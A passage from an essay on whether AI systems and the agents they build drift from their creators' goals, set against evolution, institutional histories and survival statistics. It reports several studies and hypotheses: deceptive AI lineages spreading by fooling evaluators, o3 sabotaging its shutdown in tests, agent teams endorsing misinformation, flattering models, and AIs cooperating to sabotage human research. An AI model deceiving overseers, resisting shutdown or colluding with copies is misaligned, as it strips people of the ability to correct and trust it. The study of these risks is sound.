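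Critics of the analogy have proposed comparing AI training with a single human life instead. A child who eats ice cream and enjoys it comes to want more, so what a person wants seems to follow from what the brain rewards. But the connection is imperfect. Many people who believe heroin would be intensely pleasurable refuse to try it because they have learned to value their health and families. This shows that a learner can end up with goals other than maximizing reward, and that those goals can be better.

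Yudkowsky and Soares reply that gradient descent, the standard method for training AI, has the same weakness as evolution even though it works differently. It repeatedly makes small changes to a model's internal numbers in whatever direction improves the model's score. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* argues that it therefore picks up whichever mechanism improves the score most easily, just as squirrels evolved an urge to store food because that was easier to evolve than an understanding of winter. The training data may also fail to distinguish between two goals. If people reward helpful answers, most of the training examples will fit both "be helpful" and "make the person say you are helpful."

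The objection about genes and brains removes one reason to expect a wide gap between training and goals. But this problem of ambiguity remains, because it doesn't depend on whether a process shapes a mind directly or through a genome.

### Training by people who think ahead

In a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill criticised the book's use of evolution. He argued that AI developers want good behaviour in new situations and can work towards it, whereas evolution had no goal of producing creatures that would keep maximising fitness in unfamiliar surroundings. Developers can test a system in many environments, including ones they design to provoke bad behaviour, shape it in detail during training, and to some extent look inside it. They can also train against a desire for power, which evolution often rewarded.

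One participant answered that MacAskill had treated a single step of the book's argument as the whole. On this reading, the history of evolution shows only that the connection between training and goals is complicated. The pessimistic conclusion also requires that some problems are hard to detect, that repairs often fail in new situations, and that some problems appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. MacAskill's list would then have to address those premises. But another participant doubted that many readers would understand the book this way, and thought it should have explained what happens when developers examine a system and correct it.

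*selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection, because developers, like breeders, choose which traits to keep. Breeders have produced dogs that are far gentler with people than wolves are. Paul Christiano has made the more ambitious claim that if smart, friendly people bred other people for friendliness and kept checking the results, the process would plausibly keep working far beyond present human abilities.

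One reply to this comparison is that breeders test animals in roughly the conditions where the animals will live. The concern about advanced AI is that it might one day be able to seize power, and nobody can safely test whether it would. A ruler who doubts a general's loyalty learns little by giving him one battalion at a time, because a disloyal general will wait for the whole army. Simulating the opportunity may not help if the system recognises the simulation as a test.

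This seriously limits testing, but the limit is strongest for a system that already has hidden aims and can recognise tests. Breeders start with young, weak animals and shape them over many generations, and developers can likewise examine weaker systems before they build stronger ones. How much this protects them depends on whether the weaker systems have problems similar to those of the stronger ones.

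Heylighen thinks the danger is much smaller because AI systems lack the drives that evolution gave to living things. An organism must repair and feed itself or it dies, so selection favoured creatures that seek food and avoid harm. A language model produces text for people and gets its goals from their requests. Heylighen concludes that it has no motive of its own to preserve itself or dominate anyone.

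That is a good reason not to assume that AI will have the ambitions of an animal. It doesn't answer the subagent argument, which applies even if the planner has no lasting drives and is only carrying out a request. Heylighen also objects to the idea that agents with very different aims would all seek money and power. He argues that no real system could calculate the best action across an open-ended world, so an AI that single-mindedly maximises one quantity is unrealistic. But a system can seek more money because it expects to need it, without calculating the best use of every pound.

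### Evidence from AI itself

In 2026 a critic on the online forum LessWrong argued that the evolution analogy is no longer useful. Evolution may have been a reasonable guide to AI in 2005, the critic thought, but researchers can now train systems and see how they behave in situations outside their training. In the critic's comparison, someone estimating casualties in a coming war might start with the average for past wars, but that average hardly matters once they know which countries are involved and what weapons they have.

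The critic also thought that people are less at odds with evolution than the standard story claims. Selection spreads traits, and DNA matters only as the means of passing them on. An animal that made useless extra copies of its DNA in every cell would gain nothing by it. Most people want a future with many people like themselves in it, which is fairly close to wanting their traits to continue. The critic did accept the minimal conclusion that a process that selects for one thing can produce a creature with other goals.

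Commenters defended a smaller role for the analogy. One said the real argument is that people can know that a complicated system scores well and still know little about how it does so, and therefore little about what it will do elsewhere. Evolution is one piece of evidence for that general claim. Another agreed that researchers should drop the analogies and study how AI systems work.

The critic is right about which evidence should carry more weight, but evidence from AI so far supports a mild form of the second inference. Users often rewarded language models for flattering them, and some models came to flatter people even when it did harm, including to users at risk of psychosis. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* compares this to the squirrel's urge to hide nuts. It is a clear example of a system learning something other than what its developers wanted, though the developers noticed the problem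 and could work on it, which evolution could never do.

### AIs that design their successors

In all these comparisons, people train the AI. If AI systems increasingly design the next generation of AI, a different kind of evolution may begin, in which systems that are good at producing successful successors become more common. This is close to the subagent argument, since each system is a planner that creates other agents.

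In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich discuss how far ideas from natural selection apply to AI. They observe that people who expect a superior intelligence to seek domination may be imagining one that evolved as we did. If people choose which systems continue, the process is more like domestication than natural selection, and people may choose docile systems.

Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, has turned the idea into a mathematical model. Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI can deliberately design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris therefore represents the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree, in which each program leads to new designs and never back to an old one.

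The model depends on two quantities. The first is Q_nm, the probability that program m will design program n. It depends on how m works, and people do not control it. The second is m's fitness, f_m, the amount of computing resources that people allocate to m's successors. The abundance of program n in the next generation is the sum, over every existing program m, of m's abundance multiplied by f_m and Q_nm.

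A program's immediate fitness is a poor guide to its long-term success. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 but all its descendants have fitness 2. After ten generations, A's line has 3 members (3 × 1^9) and B's has 512 (1 × 2^9). Harris measures long-term success by the "lineage exponent", the average growth factor per generation over the long run, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. A line with a lower exponent than its rivals eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

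Fitness need not rise in this model. It falls forever if every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself. Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of proposing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only makes more locked copies. These copies preserve the progress earlier programs made, and the fittest gradually take over.

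The result on deception follows from these conditions. Harris supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it. He also assumes that the two evolve independently, so a deceptive program is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. Since total fitness approaches its maximum, the population's capability and its skill at deception must both approach their maximums too.

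A made-up example shows how quickly deception could spread. Suppose the most capable programs earn 10 units of fitness from capability, and the best deceivers among them earn another 4. If honest and deceptive programs start out equally common, the ratio of deceptive to honest programs grows by a factor of 1.4 each generation. After twenty generations it is more than 800 to 1. This can happen without any program planning it, if the people in charge simply give more resources to whatever impresses them.

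The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that deception increases a program's fitness. If evaluators caught deceptive programs and cut their resources, selection would favour honesty. But this would work only if no undetected form of deception brought a program more resources than honesty did.

Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of by human judgement. Programs would then no longer gain an advantage by deceiving human evaluators, though they might still find ways to score well on a test without doing what it was meant to measure. Such tests would also be difficult to apply to qualities that people care about but cannot easily score, such as honesty in a long conversation.

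Even successful selection may not be safe. Harris shows that if the average usefulness of programs at each level of fitness is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, the population's expected usefulness will settle at the average for programs of maximum fitness. But if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, the expected outcome can be terrible even when almost every program is good.

The programs in the model do not communicate, form alliances, combine their code, or change how they design successors in response to what people do. Real systems may do all of these things, some of which would make deception easier. The model also assumes that people decide which programs get computing resources. People do not choose the programs' designs. Allocating resources is their only control over the process, and they would lose it if the programs could obtain resources for themselves.

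## What the cases share and how typical they are

Evolution is the only one of the seven cases in which nobody had a purpose for the resulting agents. In the other six, somebody had a purpose and some means of protecting it.

| Case | Why people created it | Purpose | Main controls | What changed | Who was harmed | Was control regained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin's loan funds | To help young tradesmen and build up a gift | Very precise | Fixed terms and the courts | Lending dwindled in Boston, and Philadelphia left debts uncollected | Tradesmen who got no loans | Largely, by the courts |
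| Ford Foundation | To save tax, keep the company in the family and support charity | Very vague | The family's power over the board, until 1948 | Local giving became a worldwide programme | Arguably Detroit | No |
| Polio foundation | To defeat polio | Precise and achievable | Yearly donations and volunteers | It took up new causes after the vaccine | Some polio patients who lost support | Nobody tried to close it |
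| East India Company | To trade with Asia | Fairly precise | A charter that needed renewal | A trader became a ruler | Millions of Indians | Yes, by Parliament, over 85 years |
| International bodies | To do work that states could not do alone | Varied | Votes, money and board seats | Staff helped design new bodies with weaker controls | Mainly governments that lost influence | Partly, through money and appointments |
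| OpenAI | To develop AI for public benefit | Broad, with one specific promise | A nonprofit board and a limit on profits | The limit went and investors gained influence | Possibly the charity | Partly, by two attorneys general |
| Evolution's human planners | Nobody chose to; flexible brains left more descendants | None | Continued selection | People pursue aims other than spreading genes | Nobody in the usual sense | There is no creator to regain it |

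A precise purpose did not prevent change. Franklin's terms and Roosevelt's goal were about as clear as a founder could make them, but changes in the economy made Franklin's loans unworkable, and the polio vaccine largely achieved Roosevelt's goal. Precision did give outsiders something to enforce. A court could hold Boston's managers to Franklin's dates, but it could hardly have ruled that the Ford trustees had misjudged the public welfare.

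When anyone regained control, it was usually an outside body with legal authority. Even Parliament got its chance only when the East India Company needed a loan. Creators who depended on their agents did badly, as OpenAI's directors did when the staff threatened to leave. The Fords are an exception, since they did not depend on their foundation and gave up control voluntarily.

Only one of the six institutions, the East India Company, did harm on a vast scale. It could tax people who had no way to refuse, whereas the others got their money from gifts, investment, customers or endowments. The cases therefore provide much narrower support for the fourth step of the subagent argument, that agents gather power at other people's expense, than for the second, that agents depart from what their creators wanted.

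### Four causes of drift

The simplest reason for an organisation to change course is that new people take over. Haveman and Khaire (2004) cite several earlier studies that found changes of strategy after founders left. They also note that founders often control most of an organisation's assets, so a departing founder may take away both the original idea and the power to insist on it. But organisations can also change course without new leaders. The polio foundation changed its cause under the man who had run it from the start, and OpenAI restructured under Altman, one of its founders.

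Drift can also come from goal displacement, which Sills described in voluntary associations. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of it in his essay on bureaucracy, reproduced in *Sociological Theory*. The essay starts from Max Weber's description of officials who sort every problem into a category and apply the general rule for that category, and so need no instructions for each case. Merton thought officials trained to do this reliably would come to treat obedience to the rule as the goal, and would go on applying it where it defeated its purpose.

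Merton's officials drift from their purpose because they keep acting the same way while the world changes. Franklin's requirement of two sureties did similar damage, though Boston's managers had no authority to drop it and may have had no attachment to it. The East India Company's army and taxes outlasted its original purpose for a different reason. They had come to sustain each other, so both remained when Parliament stopped the trade.

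Another sociologist, Robert Michels, studied Europe's socialist parties, especially the German one, in *Political Parties* (1911). Rule by a few should have been hardest to find there because the members believed in democracy. He argued that a mass party needs full-time leaders, who gain skills and information that ordinary members lack and so become difficult to replace. In his account, these leaders also come to depend on the party for their income and standing, so they avoid endangering the party even when its programme calls for a risk. Michels called the tendency towards rule by a few the iron law of oligarchy.

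Merton and Michels can explain the same behaviour but suggest different remedies. If officials cling to an outdated rule out of habit, a founder might help by having somebody review the rules every few years. If leaders cling to it because their jobs depend on it, the review will fail unless they can keep their livelihoods after losing the argument. The UN staff who opposed a single AIDS programme fit Michels's account well, since it would have taken over their own programmes. O'Connor fits it less well. He paid for the trial that made his foundation's main work obsolete and later gave its arthritis programme to a rival, which suggests that Michels's "iron law" has exceptions.

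A vague purpose, like the Ford Foundation's, makes it harder to correct an institution that changes course, though the vagueness doesn't give anyone a reason to change course. A clear purpose can be just as hard to enforce if only the people it restrains may decide when it applies, as with OpenAI's promise to help a rival.

### Two counts of government agencies

The cases can show how drift happens, but not how often, because famous institutions are mostly ones that lasted. Four of the six institutions in the table date from before 1940.

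The political scientist Herbert Kaufman made the first well-known count of how long government agencies last. In a 1976 book, he compared the US federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) reports that 15% of the 1923 agencies had disappeared by 1973. This seemed to confirm the common belief that government agencies hardly ever die.

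A later count gave a very different result. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the federal government's manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. He gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Even 59% understates how many will eventually end, because the count followed an agency founded in 1996 for only a year or so.

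Much of the disagreement comes from how the two men chose their agencies. Kaufman compared the agencies that existed at two dates, so he missed any that were founded and closed in between, such as one that lasted from 1930 to 1950. The agencies on his 1923 list had also survived their early years, and many performed core functions that the state had needed since it was founded. Kaufman admitted that his selection was biased towards continuity.

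To see how strong this bias can be, suppose a government founds ten agencies every year, of which six close after five years and four last a century. After a century, it will have 30 short-lived agencies (6 × 5) and 400 long-lived ones (4 × 100). Someone who surveys the existing agencies will find that 93% are long-lived, even though most of the agencies the government founds close after five years.

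The two studies also covered different kinds of agency. Kaufman looked only at agencies within executive departments, which may protect them better than independent agencies can protect themselves. Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, and he thinks more of the early agencies were created by statute. So American agencies may really have become less durable. But Lewis warns against assuming this, because people remember the old agencies that still exist and forget those that closed.

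Lewis's definition of termination also makes the loss of an agency weaker evidence that its activity stopped than the word suggests. He did not count a simple change of name or the transfer of a whole agency to a larger one. But he did count an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff and some of its work continued. For example, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a new board in the Department of Transportation to do the remaining work.

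### When agencies close, and who closes them

Lewis attributes these endings mainly to politics. An agency's yearly risk of termination was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when it was created. The risk also roughly doubled when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, since the agency's defenders were then less likely to hold either.

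The agencies of the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Depression, fared differently. Boin and colleagues traced 63 federal organisations founded between 1933 and 1936, of which only 16 still existed in 2007. More than half lasted twelve years or less. Democrats had created all of them, and a Democratic president and Congress abolished 83% of those that closed. The party could evidently close organisations it had created, at least while they were young. Relief agencies lasted eight years on average, as might be expected of emergency bodies.

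Eleven of these organisations had a sunset clause, a founding rule that set a closing date or condition. They lasted 22 years on average, against 30 for the rest. The gap is smaller than one might expect from such a clause, which adds to the doubt about closing dates that arose with charitable foundations. However, eleven cases are few, and an average can hide some very long extensions.

An agency's risk of closure seems to rise in its early years and then fall. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk for agencies created since 1946 peaked about five years after they began. They explain this with a model in which politicians do not know at first whether an agency is loyal or competent. Politicians learn mainly from rare and visible failures, and they wait for more evidence because closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse. The model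 also predicts fewer closures when deficits are high, because closure costs money in the short run, and the data fit this prediction.

A wider review supports Lewis's claim that agencies are not immortal. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Organizational Demography*, compared eleven studies of public organisations and found that an average of 54% of the organisations ended during the period studied. The share ranged from 37% to 75%, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as an ending. Some count even a change of name. Others treat the Tennessee Valley Authority as a single organisation, although it began with work on flood control, soil erosion and hydroelectric power and later ran nuclear plants.

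That disagreement affects how the polio foundation is counted. A researcher who treats a new name as an ending would record that the foundation ended in 1958, when it changed its purpose and dropped "for Infantile Paralysis" from its name. A researcher who follows the organisation itself would record that it survived the change and still exists today.

### Companies die sooner

Listed companies disappear faster than most public agencies. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) studied more than 25,000 companies traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009 and estimated their typical half-life, the time in which half of a group disappears, at about ten years. A company listed for thirty years was about as likely to disappear in the following year as one listed for five.

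A company "died" in this study when it stopped reporting sales. At the study's death rate, about 31 of 1,000 companies would remain after fifty years. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of the deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused only 8%. An acquired company's staff and machinery may carry on under a buyer whose aims are quite different from the founder's.

The counts are easier to compare as yearly risks. For the New Deal agencies and the post-1946 agencies, each figure below is the number that ended divided by the total years that all the agencies in that set existed. The other two figures assume a constant risk.

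| Count | Organisations | Result | Risk of ending in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | US agencies that existed in 1923 | 15% gone after 50 years | 0.3% |
| Boin and colleagues | US agencies founded 1933–36 | 47 of 63 gone by 2007 | 2.5% |
| Lewis | US agencies founded 1946–97 | 251 of 426 gone by 1997 | 3.8% |
| Daepp and colleagues | Listed North American companies | Half gone in about 10 years | 6.7% |

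Kuipers and colleagues report that public organisations end at an average rate of about 1.5% a year. They divide the share that ended in each study by the study's length, which understates the risk because organisations founded late were not at risk for the whole period. The same method would give Lewis's agencies a risk of just over 1% a year.

Companies may be disappearing faster than they used to. Two professors at Indiana University's Kelley School of Business found that half of the companies listed in the 1960s survived for twenty years, but only a fifth of those listed in the 1990s did (reported in Carrier Management, 2018). *Die Another Day*, by the consultancy BCG, puts the risk that a company listed in the United States will disappear within five years at 32%, up from 5% fifty years earlier. A 32% risk implies a half-life of about nine years, close to Daepp's figure. The 5% may be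 less reliable, because Daepp and colleagues found almost no deaths before 1975 in their own database, which they attribute to a bias towards survivors.

Listed companies are already survivors, since most new firms never reach a stock market. In *On the Mortality of Companies*, Richmond and Roehner (2022) fitted a curve to data on American firms from 1947 to 1954. The curve implies that 60% lasted a year and about 20% lasted ten. Firms started since 1994 have done somewhat better. They also argue that a company's risk of death falls for the first 20 or 30 years and then rises, as it does in people. The evidence for the rise is weak, because it comes from 53 large British companies that had all dropped out of the FTSE 100 share index. Leaving out the companies still in the index overstates the risk for older companies.

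The risk cannot stay constant for ever either. With a half-life of ten years, about one company in a thousand would reach its hundredth year, and one in 165 million would last 273 years, as the East India Company did. Daepp and colleagues acknowledge that some companies in Japan and Europe are several centuries old, though their result would make such ages almost impossible. A few organisations must be far more durable than the average, and historians naturally write about them.

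### How soon founders lose the top job

A founder can lose control long before the organisation dies. In *The Founder's Dilemma*, Wasserman (2011) analysed 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their companies were three years old. In the fourth year, 40% were still chief executive, and fewer than a quarter led their company when it went public.

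Wasserman sees this as a sacrifice that growth requires. Founders give up equity to attract investors and skilled staff, and he describes them as choosing between being "rich" and being "king". His later study of 6,130 American start-ups, *The throne vs. the kingdom*, found that companies were significantly less valuable when their founders still controlled the board or held the top job. OpenAI's founders faced a similar choice when they needed capital, though wealth was not their main aim.

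A firm can keep its founder's purpose after the founder loses the post, since the founder may stay on the board or choose a successor who shares the original aim. Some founders may also be glad to leave. Thompson and Chen (2015), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, studied 4,172 Danish start-ups and proposed that replacement often corrects a mismatch between the founder's ability and the quality of the business. On their account, replacement is most likely in the worst and the best firms, so a founder's departure can be a sign of either failure or success. Even so, Wasserman's figures show that founders who need outside money often give up day-to-day control within a few years, well before they die or retire.

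### Where the famous cases fit

Long survival with a changed purpose is only one possible outcome. A new firm is more likely to fail within ten years. If it succeeds, a larger company may buy it, or investors may replace its founder. A government agency may close when its opponents take office or when its creators no longer need it. The Ford Foundation and the East India Company are among the few institutions that avoided all of these outcomes for generations.

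None of these counts measures drift, so they cannot show how common it is. An organisation that lasts a century has more time to change than one that lasts five years. A change of purpose may also be why an organisation survives, as it probably was for the polio foundation. Old organisations are therefore likely to have changed more than a random sample would. Many short-lived ones may have stayed faithful to their founders until they closed, but nobody has written their histories.

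The third step of the subagent argument, that an agent persists after its task is over, looks weaker given these numbers than it did given the polio foundation's history. But the numbers are little evidence of whether organisations stop willingly, because politicians abolished many of the agencies, and many of the companies were bought or ran out of money. High death rates mostly reflect how much organisations depend on people who can refuse to support them. The same rates no longer apply to an organisation that escapes that dependence, as the East India Company did when it began to collect taxes.

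## Whether an AI planner would control its creations better than founders do

Founders lose control partly because they have to rely on other people. Henry Ford II had to appoint other people to his foundation's board, and the East India Company's directors had to appoint people to act for them in Bengal. These appointees had their own opinions, careers and debts. An AI planner might avoid this problem by copying itself. If so, its creations would be likely to drift less from its intentions than the history of institutions suggests.

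### Copying instead of delegating

One commenter on *The subagent problem is really hard* found people's failure to make subagents reassuring. Someone replied that people would be considerably better at it "if we could copy our brains and modify them at will". The commenter then suggested keeping AIs away from their own code, for instance by building them into specialised hardware. According to the next reply, that might fail too, because an AI could learn about itself by watching how it runs, and a world that has built one AI will contain plenty of tools for building others.

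A researcher who designs AI agents to accept shutdown is optimistic because AIs are easy to copy. An agent that accepts shutdown can produce others that do by copying the long list of numbers that makes it up. To produce one that resists, it would have to change those numbers without damaging the new agent's abilities, which would probably take a new round of training. Developers could watch for such training more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

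Suppose, for illustration, that a founder's purpose passes through ten handovers, from founder to board, from board to director and so on, and that each preserves 95% of what was received. The last person works with about 60% of the founder's intent (0.95^10). An AI that makes ten generations of exact copies loses nothing in the copying, but it also copies its mistakes. If the planner understood only 60% of what the requester wanted, every copy will lack the same 40%, and the requester will be no better off than the founder.

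Copies also make poor checks on each other. If two independent inspectors each have a 10% chance of missing a fault, both will miss it only 1% of the time. If two identical inspectors examine the same evidence in the same way, both will miss it 10% of the time, and adding more copies will not help.

An AI that edits itself instead of copying itself exactly can lose its aims much as a chain of people does. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) analyses this mathematically and finds that an agent that only lacks information does not become misaligned by modifying itself, because it still judges each change by its present goal. But if an agent does not always choose the best change, its alignment can deteriorate exponentially, as in the example of the ten handovers.

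Exact copies of an AI may not be allies. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. Two copies can cooperate if both want users to get good help, but they are rivals if each wants to be the one that helps. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, expects such self-centred goals to be common, because training usually has to reward an AI for what it does itself.

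A little evidence suggests that some models do care about their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when they were told that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. The second statement could explain the increase by itself.

### Teams built from one model

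Copies with compatible goals can still produce a result that none of them would have chosen alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues gave the same tasks to a single AI agent and to teams of agents running on the same model. Each agent in a team had its own role, such as research director or cost analyst.

Ten of the twelve tasks were to devise a business strategy, and were based on real cases in which US agencies had accused companies of breaking the law. One was to raise a regional bank's profits. The company in the original case, Countrywide Financial, had raised its own through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were to program a news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The main model was Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic trained to follow a published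 set of principles.

The teams did better than the single agents at meeting the business goals and worse at following the principles. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters gave the teams' strategies an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' strategies 0.72. Single agents refused tasks more often, which raised their scores, but refusals accounted for only about 22% of the gap that an AI grader found.

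The transcripts suggest why. Managers divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, thought only about those jobs. Agents with broader roles raised ethical concerns, but their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one programming run, an agent that had written a fairly balanced method for ranking articles approved a colleague's plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible. Nobody had given these agents conflicting aims, so dividing up the work can cause agency loss by itself.

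The table shows how far teams scored below single agents on following the principles. With a newer model, Opus 4.5, this gap nearly disappeared in two settings but not in the third.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business strategy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in OpenAI's models. They also chose tasks in which profit conflicted with principle, so the results do not show how often ordinary teams go wrong. The agents were not exact copies, since each had different instructions, but a planner that divides a large job among its copies has to do the same.

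### When the planner must train something new

A planner cannot rely on copying itself when a job needs abilities it lacks. It then has to build something more capable than itself, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats as a special kind of principal-agent problem. The original agent may not understand its own goals well enough to write them into its successor. *Embedded Agency* also draws no deep distinction between building a successor that shares your goals and keeping your own goals the same over time. An AI that improves itself therefore faces much the same problem as one that builds a separate machine.

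Some writers find this reassuring, because an AI that cannot control a successor has a reason not to build one. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models an AI that makes paperclips and could activate a second AI that specialises in gathering power. The second AI might take all the first one's resources, so the first leaves it switched off, and people keep control. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks the model assumes too much, because in it an AI can improve itself only by creating specialised power-seekers and cannot align them. He tries to reach a similar conclusion without those assumptions.

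In his example, an AI, AI1, makes paperclips and considers building a more capable AI2. If AI1 tells AI2 to collect steel, AI2 may dismantle AI1 for its metal. AI1 could instead give AI2 a copy of its own scoring rule. But if the rule counts only the clips each machine makes itself, AI2 becomes a competitor.

AI1 might avoid this by training AI2 on a single shared score. But AIs, like people, can end up valuing something other than what shaped them. AI1 may have come to value bending metal, while AI2 discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting. AI2 would make more paperclips, but it would be a failure by AI1's standard. AI1 can't copy its preference for bending directly into AI2, because that preference is spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

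Salib cites a real case of an AI that learned the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded it for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were always scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

Salib argues that an AI's willingness to build a successor depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving AI, recognising that an improved AI might have different goals, and aligning the improved AI. He considers all six possible orders and expects AIs to recognise the danger first, since most people can understand it, and to solve alignment last, since nobody has done so. An AI that developed in this order would not build a successor until it could align one. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while at roughly human ability, "at least if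 AIs have their way".

### Why an AI might build a successor anyway

Readers of Salib's argument objected that an AI could improve itself in many ways that carry little risk, such as getting faster processors, gathering better information, or making copies that delete themselves after finishing a task. Salib agreed that some changes are safer but thought they would probably bring smaller gains. He also warned that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities.

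*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes that each AI would only have to align a slightly more capable successor. Each AI might invent tools for reading its successor's internal workings, which could be easier for an AI than for a person if the two AIs "think" in the same language. Taking smaller steps helps if each step also loses much less of the original aims. Ten steps that each keep 99% of those aims keep about 90% overall, but fifty keep only about 61%.

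An AI may also have little to lose. Suppose it has a 10% chance of reaching its goal if it does nothing, because its developers will soon replace it. A successor it built would have only a 30% chance of sharing the goal, but one that shared it would have an 80% chance of reaching it. Building the successor would raise the chance of success to 24%. An AI that cared only about that chance would accept the risk that its successor had a different goal, like the planner in the salmon example.

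Another objection is that even if 99 AIs in a hundred refuse to build a successor, the hundredth can still build one. Salib thinks AIs might prevent this by cooperating, for example by showing each other their code, and might even sabotage people's research into more capable AI. But that would do little to reassure people who worry about losing control of AI.

In the section *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to improve themselves once they can. An AI that does not understand its own workings might start by building one that is easier to understand. They stress that people may not like the changes an AI wants to make. Salib's argument has the same limit, since an AI that learns to align its successors will align them with its own goals, whatever those are.

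Salib first posted his argument in May 2023, when the best models did not seem very good at AI research. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes how much this has changed. As an ordinary user, he needed only one prompt to get an AI to train as large a language model as its resources allowed. When he asked for a better version, the AI tried and tested many changes, apparently with some success.

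The AI showed no reluctance, but this was not a fair test of Salib's prediction, because the new model was far weaker than its creator and could not threaten it. Conitzer adds that AI already seems to do some of the steps in creating the next generation of models, while people do others. Salib's argument may not apply to systems that do this work on request, because it covers only AIs that have goals and some awareness of them. He leaves out tool-like systems that people could use to improve AI, though he calls them a serious danger. The planner in the subagent argument may be such a tool.

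### Loyalty to the wrong goal

Even perfect control over an agent it builds protects the requester only if the planner has the right goal. Suppose the retired teacher asks for as many salmon as possible in her river by October. The planner creates a completely loyal agent, which buys fish from a hatchery and releases them into the river on 30 September. The weirs are still there and the fish soon die, even though the agent pursued exactly the goal the planner gave it. A human manager who cared less about the exact wording might have removed the weirs.

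*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares such requests to incomplete contracts. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people fail to foresee events, extra clauses take effort, and courts cannot verify everything. AI designers leave gaps in their instructions for similar reasons.

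Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply terms that nobody wrote down. Courts supplied a missing term for Franklin's loan fund when they decided who should manage it after Boston no longer had selectmen. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can fill such gaps as people do. Language models now encode a great deal about human customs, but the teams that Shen and colleagues tested show that a model can encode a principle and still not apply it.

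Tighter control can make an incomplete instruction more harmful. Economists have found that it can be better to weaken the reward for easily measured work, so that the agent does not neglect other work. A planner that holds its agent strictly to the number of salmon does the opposite. An agent's loyalty to its original instruction can also make that instruction harder to correct. When the parties to a contract discover that its terms are wrong, one may have to pay the other to accept new ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that people might similarly have to "buy out" a highly strategic AI before it would accept a better goal in place of its first.

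A planner with no goals of its own is even less involved in what happens later. It will include supervision in its plan if that makes the stated goal more likely to be achieved, but not to protect something the requester forgot to mention. Once it has delivered the plan, it has no reason to check on the agent. A living founder can notice that something has gone wrong, as Henry Ford II did, even if he can no longer fix it.

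Designing a planner to accept correction does not solve this problem. As Armstrong points out in *The subagent problem is really hard*, an AI that will accept new goals later does not yet care about them. It therefore has no reason yet to build subagents that will obey those goals.

Conitzer raises a related objection to handing alignment research over entirely to AI. He thinks help from capable AI is useful, but if people withdraw completely, their last alignment work is building the AI that does the research. He doubts they can do that well when they do not yet understand which outcomes to guard against. People who stay involved may also stop exercising judgement. Conitzer asks whether a judge deciding on bail would ever overrule a system that labels someone high-risk, and he expects it to be even harder to overrule a superhuman AI that vouches for its successor.

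### Whether cleverer agents cost more

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that agents are dangerous simply because they are more capable than the people relying on them. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* he responds to Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AIs pursue easily measured goals and slowly gain influence until people cannot regain control. Hanson reads Christiano as claiming that agency losses would grow so fast that having more capable agents would leave people worse off.

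Hanson finds no support in the large economic literature on principals and agents for the idea that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Economists have found that delegation is harder when agents can hide their actions, when results are a noisy guide to effort, or when agents can easily coordinate. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses from delegation still tend to be modest. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old king choosing people to run his kingdom, and doubts that the king would do better with less capable ones.

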